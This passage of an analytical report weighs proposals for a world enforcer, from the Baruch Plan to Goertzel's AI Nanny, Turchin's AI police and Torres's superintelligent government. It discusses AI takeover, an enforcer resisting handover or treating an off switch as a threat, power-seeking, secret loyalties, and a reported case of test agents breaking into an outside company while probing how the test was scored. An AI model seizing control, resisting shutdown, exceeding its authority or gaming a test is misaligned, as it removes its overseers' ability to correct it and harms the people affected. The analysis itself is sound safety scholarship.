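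A bad forecast also made compromise less likely, because negotiators who expected decades of American superiority had little reason to give it up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Two senior science advisers had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

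This history partly supports premise 5, because two governments that understood the danger still failed to create a world authority. But nobody ever tried such an authority, so the history cannot show that it would have failed at its job.

The plan's history also suggests that replacing human governance with a machine would be difficult. Rival states would have to agree to build and obey it, or one state would have to impose it on the others. A government that would not give up its veto to a UN agency has even more reason to refuse an enforcer it could never overrule. Imposing one would be hard too. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, yet Byrnes found that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviet Union.

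### Eight decades without a world authority

Zaidi and Dafoe trace the growth in nuclear weapons from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The number peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. By the mid-1960s each superpower could strike back even after a surprise attack, partly because its missile submarines were hard to find. Neither could expect to win by striking first, and many strategists credit this balance with keeping the peace.

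The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, slowed the spread of the bomb. It recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the members' nuclear material to check that none of it goes into weapons.

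The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires much less of states than Baruch's plan would have. Countries own their nuclear plants, and inspectors mostly check their records of nuclear material. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member until the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

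Bostrom considers the superpowers' limited disarmament a failure and attributes it to the lack of an authority strong enough to enforce a treaty. An optimist might reply that governments would have tried harder if the danger had been greater. Bostrom thinks this is possible but calls it shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization.

Critics of a world authority can point out that civilization has survived for 81 years with only deterrence, treaties and limited inspection, and that no central body gained the power to rule everyone. A world authority might have removed the bombs, but it might also have become a tyranny or started a war by trying to disarm a country that refused.

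Eight decades without a nuclear attack could partly be luck. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent every year, the world would have a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without one, and a 63 per cent chance of at least one in the next hundred years. The record is therefore good evidence against an annual risk of 5 or 10 per cent, but not against a risk of 1 per cent, which would still be intolerable over a century.

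There were close calls. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases that controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low.

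The physics of the bomb also helped limited controls succeed. The UN Commission's scientists found in 1946 that uranium and thorium were the only raw materials for nuclear fuel. Turning them into bomb material takes large plants, which inspectors can look for and individuals can't build. The success of limited controls is therefore poor evidence that they would work on anything like Bostrom's "easy nukes".

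### Why Type-1 dangers ask more

The Baruch Plan would have policed mines, factories and governments. Guarding against a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a few individuals could devastate civilization, would require every state to police its own citizens and a world authority to make sure that every state did so.

One uncooperative country matters far more in that situation. In 1946 few countries could have built a bomb, and a small country without uranium or factories could have stayed outside the plan with little harm. But a lone attacker could work wherever the police were weakest. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members had a 99 per cent chance of keeping an adequate system running. If their chances were independent, the probability that all 193 succeeded would be only 14 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if only nine countries mattered.

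Baruch also relied on warning time and fear of punishment. His 12 months would have given other governments time to respond if a country seized a plant, and that country's leaders would have had a great deal to lose. He could have counted on neither against someone making a weapon at home, with or without the veto. To stop such a person, the authority would need to be able to enter any country and take over its policing before an attack, which is far more than the great powers refused to accept in 1946.

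### Security in the name of humanity

Some critics object to treating humanity's survival as a security problem. In 2020, the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed a policy of "existential security", meaning protection against threats to humanity's survival. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that such a policy could legitimize "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

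According to one theory of how governments use the word "security", people accept emergency measures they would normally reject when leaders persuade them that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. These measures can end when a threat such as an advancing army goes away. But a risk can be distant and uncertain, so a government that treats risks as threats may never have a reason to end the measures. Somebody must also decide what counts as humanity's interest, and that is likely to be whoever is already powerful.

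The Baruch Plan fits this criticism rather well. Baruch spoke for "the peoples of the world", but the instructions to Acheson's committee, quoted in Acheson (1946), were to study the safeguards needed to protect the American government. Secrecy also gave Groves great influence over policy, because few people knew enough to challenge his 20-year forecast. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also presented as a benefit to everyone, but it lets five countries keep the weapons it denies to the rest.

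Hobson and Corry are less fair to Bostrom, who stops short of advocating the extensive emergency measures they attribute to him. Their criticism also doesn't make the dangers smaller. Lewis-Jones (2025) uses the same idea to reach the opposite conclusion in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, arguing that nuclear war is an objective threat to humanity's existence and that the liberal international order has left it in place by prioritising the maintenance of the nuclear order. Both sides could accept that any world authority should have narrow emergency powers that expire unless its members renew them. These limits would be much easier to impose on a treaty organisation than on a machine that nobody could overrule.

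### AI agreements in 2026

International agreements on AI are far weaker than what Baruch proposed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Four days earlier the United States had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Neither arrangement creates an international body that could inspect a laboratory or punish a violation.

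Zaidi and Dafoe argue that AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology because private companies develop most of it, people already use it throughout the economy, and outsiders would find it harder to verify what a country was doing. They add that a secure ability to retaliate limits how much a country gains from more nuclear weapons, whereas the advantage from better AI has no obvious limit. But in 2021 they also thought that the great powers knew more about one another than they had in 1946, and that their interests were less directly opposed.

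## Goertzel's AI Nanny and the policing of AI itself

Since governments have not agreed on a world authority, some writers would give enforcement to an AI, but with strict limits. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, have little ability to change itself, and give up power by a set date.

The best-known version is by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), whose *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* compares the machine to a nanny who looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The machine would delay the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI transforms the world faster than people can follow, until researchers understood how to make the result good. Goertzel admits that the idea irritates him because he hates bosses. He asks for serious analysis of it but does not call for anyone to start building it.

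### How the Nanny would work

Goertzel's Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would watch the world through a network of online and physical surveillance systems, and act through a huge force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic controls in buildings. Its software would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve an explicit list of goals, which contains most of the safeguards.

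| Programmed goal | What it is for | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Do not change these goals | Stops the machine drifting | A mistake in the goals would also be permanent |
| Do not rapidly become more intelligent | Keeps it predictable | How much learning is too much |
| Avoid acts that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them | Prevents tyranny | The machine has to guess people's opinions, and minorities get no protection |
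| Prevent technologies that threaten its work | Stops rival AIs and other dangers | An off switch is also a threat to its work |
| Consider whether it has misread its goals | Allows correction | The machine decides whether its critics are right |
| Help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Makes the wait comfortable | It has a reason to intervene almost everywhere |
| Cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Keeps its rule temporary | Nobody could force it to go |

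Goertzel rests the proposal on five premises. The first three are that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with less skill and money, and that people are losing the ability to monitor what others develop. The fourth is that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgement, that a permanent or very long limit on new technology would be bad. Hanson had seen no data showing that small groups have become more destructive, which counts against the second premise.

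The fifth premise separates Goertzel from writers who want a permanent ruler, but only slightly. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever. The temporary and permanent machines could differ only in one line of their list of goals.

### Whether a limited guardian is easier to build

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI safety at the Singularity Institute, disputed Goertzel's fourth premise. They argued that building a safe Nanny might require solving most or all of the problems of "friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals stay good for humanity however intelligent it becomes. LessWrong's online reference entry *FAI-complete* uses that term for any task that requires solving those problems.

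To carry out an order to prevent dangerous technology, an AI Nanny would have to decide what counts as dangerous, how much harm it may do to prevent it, and which side effects people would mind. Stopping all research on viruses, for example, would also stop work on vaccines. To avoid acts that most people would oppose, the machine would have to predict their reaction to plans they hadn't been told about. A machine that could do all this reliably would already understand a great deal of what people value, and it would have to act on that understanding while controlling robots all over the world.

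Goertzel replies that a Nanny avoids the hardest part because it would stay roughly as its builders made it. Nobody knows how to make an AI keep its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and he sees an irreducible uncertainty in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself. Building a Nanny would be "merely" a very difficult engineering project.

He is right that this removes a problem, but it may not remove enough of them. Suppose safe superintelligence depends on solving ten independent problems, and researchers have a 90 per cent chance of solving each one in time. They would have a 35 per cent chance of solving all ten. If a Nanny let them skip three, the chance would rise to 48 per cent, so the Nanny would be easier to build safely but would still go wrong more often than not. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has counted the real problems or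 shown that they are independent.

The builders would also have to anticipate loopholes in the ban on self-improvement. Any machine that learns changes itself a little, and a machine forbidden to become more intelligent could write a separate, better program to help it.

Goertzel likens the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. Such a large gap in intelligence is another weakness of his proposal, because people could hardly check the Nanny's reasoning, just as apes cannot check a human's. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, conclude that such a Nanny would be as hard to control as any other superintelligence. They hope that people might be able to control a weaker one that could still police research. But Goertzel needs the large gap, because his Nanny has to recognize and stop anyone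 building something smarter.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection also has limits. According to LessWrong, calling a task FAI-complete does not imply that an unrestricted friendly AI would be easier to build. One critic did claim that the Nanny would be harder to build, because it must be just as safe and also do a particular job. Goertzel finds this wholly implausible, and the claim does seem too strong, because builders who give the Nanny that job don't have to decide what the far future should look like.

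A program that only watched large computing centres and reported unusual activity to human officials would be much easier to build, because it would need little understanding of human values. Goertzel's machine, by contrast, is supposed to help abolish death. Cutting tasks from its list would strengthen his reply, but it would also make the machine less like an enforcer that could replace human institutions.

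### Why would it hand over power?

Rulers who leave office on time do so partly because soldiers, officials and judges would stop obeying them if they stayed. The Nanny's robots would keep obeying it, so its departure would depend entirely on its goals working as intended, up to two centuries after people wrote them.

Goertzel answers that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. This addresses the fear of corruption, but not a concern raised by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems with almost any goal would seek resources and power because these would help achieve it. Goertzel thinks this applies mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength. But even without rivals, a machine instructed to fight disease and scarcity has a reason to stay in power if it calculates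 that its successor might do the job worse.

Several of the goals would also conflict at the handover. A more intelligent AI could threaten the Nanny's work, yet somebody has to develop one before the Nanny can hand over power. After generations of safety, a strong majority of people might want the Nanny to stay, and the rule against unpopular acts would then forbid the handover. As the goals are worded, the Nanny would also pass power to another machine whether or not anyone had shown that machine to be safe. Goertzel suggests that if the hard problems remained unsolved after 200 years, people could launch the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more. He recommends patience if they solve the problems after only 20 years, since they would have to wait another 180.

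Two centuries is also a long time for software to go without a serious fault. If the Nanny had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of coming to misinterpret its duty to leave, the chance that it still understood that duty after 200 years would be about 82 per cent. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, that chance would be about 13 per cent.

Engineers could try to make the AI Nanny's departure automatic, for example by using hardware that stops working on a set date. But a machine that runs the world's robot factories could replace its own parts, and might classify this as protecting its work. Goertzel more practically advises getting a feel for the machine before giving it too much power. Such a trial could reveal obvious mistakes, but not how the machine would behave once nobody could stop it. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after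 the machine took charge.

### Turchin's narrow AI police

Alexey Turchin, one of the writers who thought Goertzel's Nanny too intelligent to control, proposes a simpler machine in *Narrow AI Nanny*. He assumes that nobody can make self-improving superintelligence safe, so somebody has to prevent it everywhere. He thinks only AI could do that, so his plan relies on a narrow AI to stop anyone from building a superintelligent one.

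Turchin's solution is to remove one of the properties that make advanced AI dangerous. Designers could remove its independence, by using it only to extend a human mind, or its artificial origin, by copying a human mind into a computer. Turchin chooses to remove its generality, which leaves narrow AI. Narrow AI does particular tasks well, such as finding hidden connections in police databases, and gets its power from huge quantities of data.

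He sets out four steps:

1. A country uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all others, and knows that it has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take control of the world.
3. It builds a global surveillance system, the "AI police", which watches for unauthorized AI research, biological threats and nuclear weapons.
4. It bans advanced AI research altogether, or lets it advance slowly by some safe path.

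Turchin thinks this is most likely to start in the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower. He calls the plan the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, but says he does not recommend it because it amounts to a war against the whole world. He would prefer a United Nations committee on global risks, though he thinks it would also need AI police.

The plan depends heavily on a country judging its lead correctly. In 1947 the Soviet Union vaguely claimed that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, so the Americans could not be sure how far ahead they were. A country that overestimated its lead could start a world war. Turchin also expects any decisive advantage from narrow AI to last no more than a year.

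Even if the takeover worked, the AI police would take orders from whoever ran it. This largely avoids the problem of giving a machine the right goals, but it conflicts with the fifth premise of the argument for an enforcer, that nobody could safely trust human institutions with such power. Turchin himself lists permanent tyranny, corruption and terrorism against the new order among the dangers. He adds that centralized systems often have a blind spot at their centre. A world government might fail to foresee new threats if it refused to develop better AI, but developing it would raise the control problem again.

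Turchin wrote when narrow AI was advancing and general AI was lagging, and he hoped to use the time before general AI caught up. That time may have passed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, among the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks. Anyone building AI police today would probably start with a similar model, which would already have much of the generality Turchin wanted to leave out.

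### Four ways to make every AI safe

Most work on AI safety tries to make one system safe. Turchin and colleagues call this a local solution, because it does nothing about an AI that somebody else builds. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth, and they sort these solutions by how many advanced AIs would exist under each.

| Group | How it would work | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A ban, or control of something scarce, such as the world's roughly 200 chip factories | Enforcement needs something close to a world government |
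| One AI | The first powerful AI stops anyone from making another | Other countries could treat this as an act of war |
| Many AIs | A network of AIs keeps any rogue one from taking over | The AIs might fight, or might join forces |
| Humans within AI | People extend their minds with AI or become part of it | More capable people could also do more harm |

Goertzel's Nanny belongs to the "one AI" group. Goertzel can conceive of one party installing it without asking permission, or of the most powerful governments doing so by cooperating more closely than they do today. Turchin and colleagues think that creating it may require a united world government. They compare one cooperative route, an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, to Baruch's plan to centralize nuclear work. The laboratory would face the same obstacle as that plan, since the leading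 countries would first have to give up their own projects.

If a country took the forceful route and announced that its first superintelligence would shut down everyone else's, rivals might attack to prevent its completion. Turchin and colleagues point out that the intention alone could provoke them. Other strategists expect states to sabotage any foreign project that seems close to dominance, and see the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. If they are right, nobody could openly build an enforcer without the consent of the other great powers.

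### When AI is the dangerous technology

So far in this report, AI has appeared mostly as a tool that might help make or stop some other weapon. AI could also be the black ball itself, even if its makers learned how to make it obey.

An alignment researcher described such a scenario in 2024. The first AIs as capable as people will probably follow instructions, because obedience is easier to achieve than good values and because their owners like being in charge. The researcher expects gradual progress, so no early owner will have an overwhelming lead. Owners could try to sabotage every rival project and then monitor the world to prevent new ones, but this might fail or lead to nuclear war, and they may not dare to try. More and more people will then acquire obedient AIs that can improve themselves, until someone orders one to hide, grow stronger and take over.

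The researcher compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Here the players meet only once, since whoever strikes first probably wins, and the number of players keeps growing. If each owner had a 0.1 per cent chance of striking in any year, nine owners, as many as there are nuclear-armed states, would have a 64 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without an attack. For 100 owners, the chance would be less than 1 per cent.

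Readers' sharpest objection was that the argument contradicts itself. If whoever attacks first wins, an early owner could have attacked to stop the spread. But if stopping the spread is too hard, a later attacker could not keep new rivals from appearing either. The reply is that attacking might become easier with time. Early owners could be too weak or too cautious, while a later one with better weapons and less concern for casualties might succeed. That is possible, but it requires attack to gain on defence as both sides' AIs improve, which the scenario assumes without showing.

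Others doubted that attack has such an advantage. One reader thought biology was the closest case and did not expect other fields to work the same way. Another argued that more owners might strengthen deterrence, because everyone else would have a reason to unite against an aggressor. A third pointed out that all the owners would have superhuman advice, which might include warnings of disaster and a bargain that no human negotiator had seen. Good advice would help a cautious government more than it would restrain Aum's leaders, who wanted the disaster.

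After the discussion, the researcher still thought a handful of governments might manage for a while, but not indefinitely. The remaining hope was that the first few owners would see the danger, agree to a worldwide halt and use their own AIs to enforce it. This enforcer would be run by a coalition and, unlike Goertzel's, would leave several parties with the power to withdraw.

Nielsen reached a related conclusion in 2025 without assuming that anyone would attempt a takeover. He argued that the basic danger is the power that comes from understanding nature deeply, whoever holds it. A superintelligence might quickly find recipes for ruin that people would have taken centuries to discover, or would never have found. Its makers could train it to refuse dangerous requests, but other groups would remove the refusals or build versions without them. Nielsen also thinks that alignment research speeds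 up these dangers by making AI easier to sell, while doing little to prevent the spread of dangerous technologies.

Supporters of an enforcer can reply that partial defences only delay catastrophe, while an aligned superintelligence could protect the world permanently, perhaps while leaving existing institutions alone and intervening only against threats to humanity's survival. That answers Nielsen only if the aligned superintelligence also stops everyone else's AI systems. Alignment makes an enforcer safer to use, but stopping the other systems is a separate task, and the governments and companies that own them would have strong reasons to resist.

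### Building the enforcer from what it must suppress

An AI that polices other AI has to come from the technology it is meant to suppress. Its builders would need a system at least as capable as anything they wanted to stop, so they would have to go through the dangerous stage of research before any enforcer existed to protect them. Their methods could leak, and their progress would give rivals a reason to hurry.

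This is logically consistent. Police officers carry guns to stop armed criminals, and the nuclear powers try to keep others from getting the bomb. A defender can also point out that one dangerous project is better than many. If ten laboratories each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 65 per cent. An enforcer that came first and stopped the other nine would reduce the total risk even if building it carried a 50 per cent risk.

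In this calculation, the enforcer is the safer choice only if it arrives before the other projects become dangerous and all ten are certain to go ahead without it. If a treaty or controls on advanced chips could stop seven of them, the remaining three would carry a combined risk of 27 per cent, well below the enforcer's 50 per cent chance of disaster. Racing to be first would probably also make the enforcer project riskier.

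The circularity most weakens the claim that an enforcer would spare people from having to govern AI themselves. People would first have to decide which project becomes the enforcer, check that it is safe and hold back the others in the meantime. Human institutions that can do all of that may be able to manage without the enforcer, and if they can't do it, nobody can be confident that the winning project will be safe.

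### How fast capabilities spread

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify, gives a rough idea of how long a developer can keep a capability to itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. The average gap on the index was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

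The lag in cyber security may be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The news site The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 set a new standard for open models in a joint British and American test but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, and that its safeguards did not block those tasks.

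Rival closed developers can catch up as well. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated attacks. According to Digital Watch, AISI had already seen a jump in ability in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and took the two results as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family.

These figures suggest that the spread of powerful AI would be hard to prevent, which is the main reason for wanting an enforcer, but also that there would be little time to install one. A developer with a lead of four to seven months would have to build a worldwide system of control in that time, and the negotiators of the Baruch Plan needed more than six months to reach their first vote. An AI that was rapidly improving itself might do far more in that time than a human government could, but none of these tests shows that such an AI exists.

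The same lead could help defenders, because developers can let the people who protect hospitals, banks and power grids use a new model before anyone can download an equally capable one. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lead leaves defenders less time to prepare. Lengthening it by a few months, for example through better security at the laboratories, would be a much smaller step than policing the world.

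### Agents that exceeded their authority

The 2024 scenario and Turchin's police proposal both assume that AI systems will do what their owners tell them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into a real outside company. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined in. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

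Given that motive, the episode is evidence that agents can go far beyond their instructions while pursuing an ordinary goal, which is what critics fear from a Nanny ordered to end scarcity. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power for its own sake. The agents were also experimental systems under test, and nobody had designed them to guard anything. A purpose-built enforcer might be more reliable, but its builders would have to show this before giving it control of the world's robots. A test of its restraint is useful only if the machine does not try to get around the test.

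The incident matters for "many AIs" solutions, in which AIs keep watch on one another, because hundreds of agents that should have been working separately cooperated in something none of them had permission to do. A network of AI police would need members that report such behaviour instead of joining it, but copies of a single model are likely to share the same faults. Using models from several developers would make their mistakes less alike, although the developers would have to agree on what the police should enforce.

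## Torres's proposal for government by a friendly superintelligence

Goertzel intended his Nanny as a temporary system to delay more advanced AI. Phil Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, proposed replacing the state with a superintelligence. The 2019 chapter *Superintelligence and the future of governance* is the fullest statement of premises 5 to 7: that human institutions cannot protect civilization, that a superintelligence could, and that building one is therefore better than the alternatives.

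### From spreading weapons to a new social contract

Torres argues that dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and violent uses, are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars respond that states should become a little "less liberal" and adopt mass surveillance. But in Torres's view, the same spread of power is weakening states' ability to enforce the law. Torres concludes that the only plausible escape is a "supersingleton", a single world order run by a friendly superintelligence under a "post-singularity social contract".

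In the Nautilus article *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), Torres describes the old social contract. The 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes justified the state as a bargain in which people give up certain freedoms in return for protection and a neutral referee that settles disputes, punishes theft and murder, and enforces agreements. If anyone anywhere can attack anyone else, the state can no longer keep its side of the bargain. Torres would give the referee's job to a machine designed to govern fairly. People would still live under surveillance, but as long as the machine ruled like Plato's philosopher king, they would not have to worry constantly about someone misusing the data.

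Torres takes the word "omniviolence" from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. It refers to a world in which very few people can kill very many. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people send about 10 million tiny armed drones into New York. If one drone in ten killed one person, the attack would kill a million people.

That would be one of the worst crimes in history, but it would take about 1,230 attacks on that scale to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The attackers would also need to buy 10 million drones and the explosives to arm them, so ordinary police would have a good chance of noticing. The example makes the first step easier to picture, but a hypothetical scenario can't provide the data that Hanson found missing.

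### Why states fail and what a machine would change

Another of Torres's examples comes from *The Future of Violence*, a book by Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum. In this hypothetical case, a man in Nigeria tricks women and girls into downloading malware that records them, then blackmails them. A man in California did the same thing, and he went to prison for six years after the FBI caught him. If he had lived elsewhere, he might have escaped punishment, because many countries lack the will or the means to prosecute such crimes or extradite suspects.

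The two men use the same technology, and the only difference is whether a border separates them from the FBI. Extradition agreements and better-funded police would help, and neither requires a superintelligence. States fail to stop attacks for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Why a state fails | What a superintelligence might add | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is abroad | Authority everywhere, if every country submits | Extradition, joint policing or a human world authority |
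| Officials cannot watch everyone | Constant attention to every feed | Simpler AI that refers cases to officers |
| Officials abuse their power | No personal motives, if its goals are right | Courts, outside inspectors and limited terms of office |
| Harmless and harmful preparations look alike | Little, until the attacker does something distinctive | Vaccines, air filters and other defences |
| Attack is much cheaper than defence | Perhaps new defences | Slowing the dangerous research |

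The first problem is a lack of political power, which intelligence alone would not provide. A machine has the clearest advantage on the second, but a much less capable machine would have most of that advantage too. The third disappears only if the builders have given the superintelligence the right goals, which Torres assumes by calling it friendly.

The failure of states therefore doesn't show that a machine would succeed. Torres's third step even creates a problem for the fourth. If cheap weapons allow individuals to defeat a state, those individuals could also attack the machine's cameras, power stations and data centres. A defender could reply that a superintelligence would anticipate such attacks far better than any government. That may be true, but the weakness of governments is no evidence for it.

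It is also unclear whether states are getting weaker overall. The technologies that help a blackmailer reach victims abroad also help governments track their own citizens, as the police in Xinjiang do. Even if Torres is right about crimes that cross borders, states may not be losing power at home.

### Is it the only plausible escape?

Torres argues for the supersingleton by ruling out the alternatives, on the grounds that liberal states cannot detect the attackers and illiberal states are losing the ability to stop them. A podcast interview, *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence*, also discusses giving up dangerous technologies, and whether that would be any more fantastical than a benevolent AI.

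An argument by elimination works only if its list of options is complete, and this one omits several. Governments could monitor purchases instead of people, spread defences such as clean indoor air, or give a treaty organisation narrow powers over a few materials. People could also run a world authority themselves and use AI only as a tool. Each option has serious weaknesses, but showing that each is unlikely to be enough does not show that all of them would fail. If three measures each had an independent 15 per cent chance of being enough, the chance that at least one would be enough is about 39 per cent. Measures that would each fail alone might also succeed in combination.

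Ruling out the alternatives also does not make the remaining option work. A patient who has run out of proven treatments may reasonably try an experimental one, but only if it is unlikely to leave him worse off.

Torres qualifies the claim that government by superintelligence is the "only plausible escape". The chapter limits this claim to "our present vantage point". In Nautilus, Torres calls the idea "a fantastical proposal", notes that even today's use of AI in the justice system is full of problems, and asks whether anyone has a better idea. Torres also allows that a completely new idea might emerge, or that defenders' technology might stay ahead of attackers'. If defenders do stay ahead, the argument fails at its first step.

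The chapter's practical conclusion is more modest than its vision of government. It presents the spread of weapons as a new reason to prioritize the control problem, the problem of making sure a superintelligence improves human well-being. Someone who would never hand power to a machine could still agree, because other people may build a superintelligence for their own reasons.

Torres's wider views have since changed. According to Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical article about a group of futurist movements that Torres opposes, Torres was once a longtermist philosopher, one who gives great weight to effects on the far future, but came to see longtermism as deeply harmful. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) is "quite skeptical" that AI will doom humanity and dismisses one prominent forecast of an AI catastrophe as mostly science fiction.

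Neither change retracts the supersingleton proposal. The 2019 argument does not need longtermism, because the collapse of law and order would be terrible for people alive today. The scepticism about AI is harder to reconcile with the argument. Someone can consistently think that a superintelligence is possible and unlikely to kill everyone. But if the doubt is about whether anyone will build a superintelligence in the foreseeable future, it applies equally to a friendly one.

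### Consent to a ruler nobody can remove

Torres calls the new arrangement a contract, which implies that people agree to it. The most direct way to agree would be a worldwide vote. If 90 per cent voted in favour, about 820 million people would still be ruled by a superintelligence they had rejected, and unlike the losers of an election, they might never get to vote again. Within about a century, almost everyone who had voted would be dead, and the superintelligence would be ruling people who had never voted on it.

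Some philosophers have also argued that people can consent to a government without voting. John Locke held that people who live in a country and enjoy its protection tacitly agree to obey its laws. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. People who dislike their national government can sometimes emigrate, but under a world government they would have no other country to move to.

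A more promising approach for Torres is to ask what reasonable people would accept if they understood the danger. Most would probably prefer surveillance to dying in an engineered plague. But they would also want a way to dismiss the ruler if it turned out badly, so their hypothetical consent does not cover a protector they could never remove. Even Hobbes, who wanted a sovereign with almost unlimited power, thought people owed obedience only as long as the sovereign could protect them. If a superintelligence failed to protect people, they might be unable to stop obeying it even though they had every right to.

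Hobbes's bargain also relies on a rough equality between people. In his state of nature, even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help, so everyone has a reason to make peace. The weapons Torres describes would make people even more equal in this way. A superintelligence would not share this vulnerability, so its only reason to keep its promises would be whatever goals its builders had managed to give it.

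Rost argues that modern theories of legitimate government run into the same difficulty, because they assume that rulers and ruled have broadly comparable minds. The philosopher David Estlund warns against moving from "expert" to "boss", since knowing better than others does not by itself give anyone the right to command them. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by a wise elite because no human group has shown the necessary knowledge and virtue. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, but that would not be evidence of its virtue.

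Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to a machine. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People don't have to understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. An enforcer's record would consist mostly of disasters that never happened. If it reported that it had stopped 40 plots in a year, the public would have to rely on evidence that the machine itself had collected. Officials made similar claims for the collection of American telephone records, and outsiders who read the files found most of those claims overstated.

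Philip Pettit's theory of freedom is the least favourable to Torres's proposal. Under it, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even someone who never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this test, even a perfectly benevolent enforcer would dominate everyone unless they had an effective way to control it. The same would be true of the "God Machine" in a thought experiment by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. That machine monitors everyone's thoughts but alters them only to prevent grave wrongs, so most people would never notice it.

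Rost considers a theory based on trusteeship the most accommodating. Children do not choose their legal guardian, but the guardian must act in their interest, and a court can end the arrangement. A machine could govern on similar terms only if some human body kept the power to dismiss it and could tell when to do so. The podcast includes a discussion of why mass surveillance must be asymmetrical, so that the public does not watch the watchers. Asymmetrical surveillance would leave the human body with little independent information about the machine.

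In practice, there might be no vote or contract. The philosopher William MacAskill describes another route in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). A company, country or group of countries that builds a superintelligence has to decide whose orders it follows, and the most obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AI then improved very quickly and soon did nearly all the world's work, that board could end up deciding what happened to everyone else, including whether to share its power.

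MacAskill also describes three ways a few people could take control of such a project. They could make the AI loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, build a secret loyalty into it, or keep its most powerful abilities for themselves. The AI could then work exactly as its controllers intended and still be a disaster for the rest of the world.

### Could its rule last?

The harm done by a captured or misaligned enforcer would depend partly on how long it stayed in power. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could entrench a global government, and their warning applies to a machine enforcer too. Past regimes have fallen because rulers died, heirs quarrelled, soldiers mutinied or neighbours invaded. Software does not grow old, its operators can check each copy against a stored original, robot soldiers need not mutiny, and a world government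 would have no neighbours to invade it.

Wolf Tivy argues the opposite in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*. No singleton could stay stable, he argues, because it would have to both preserve its original goals and remain a single agent, and nothing we know of reliably does either.

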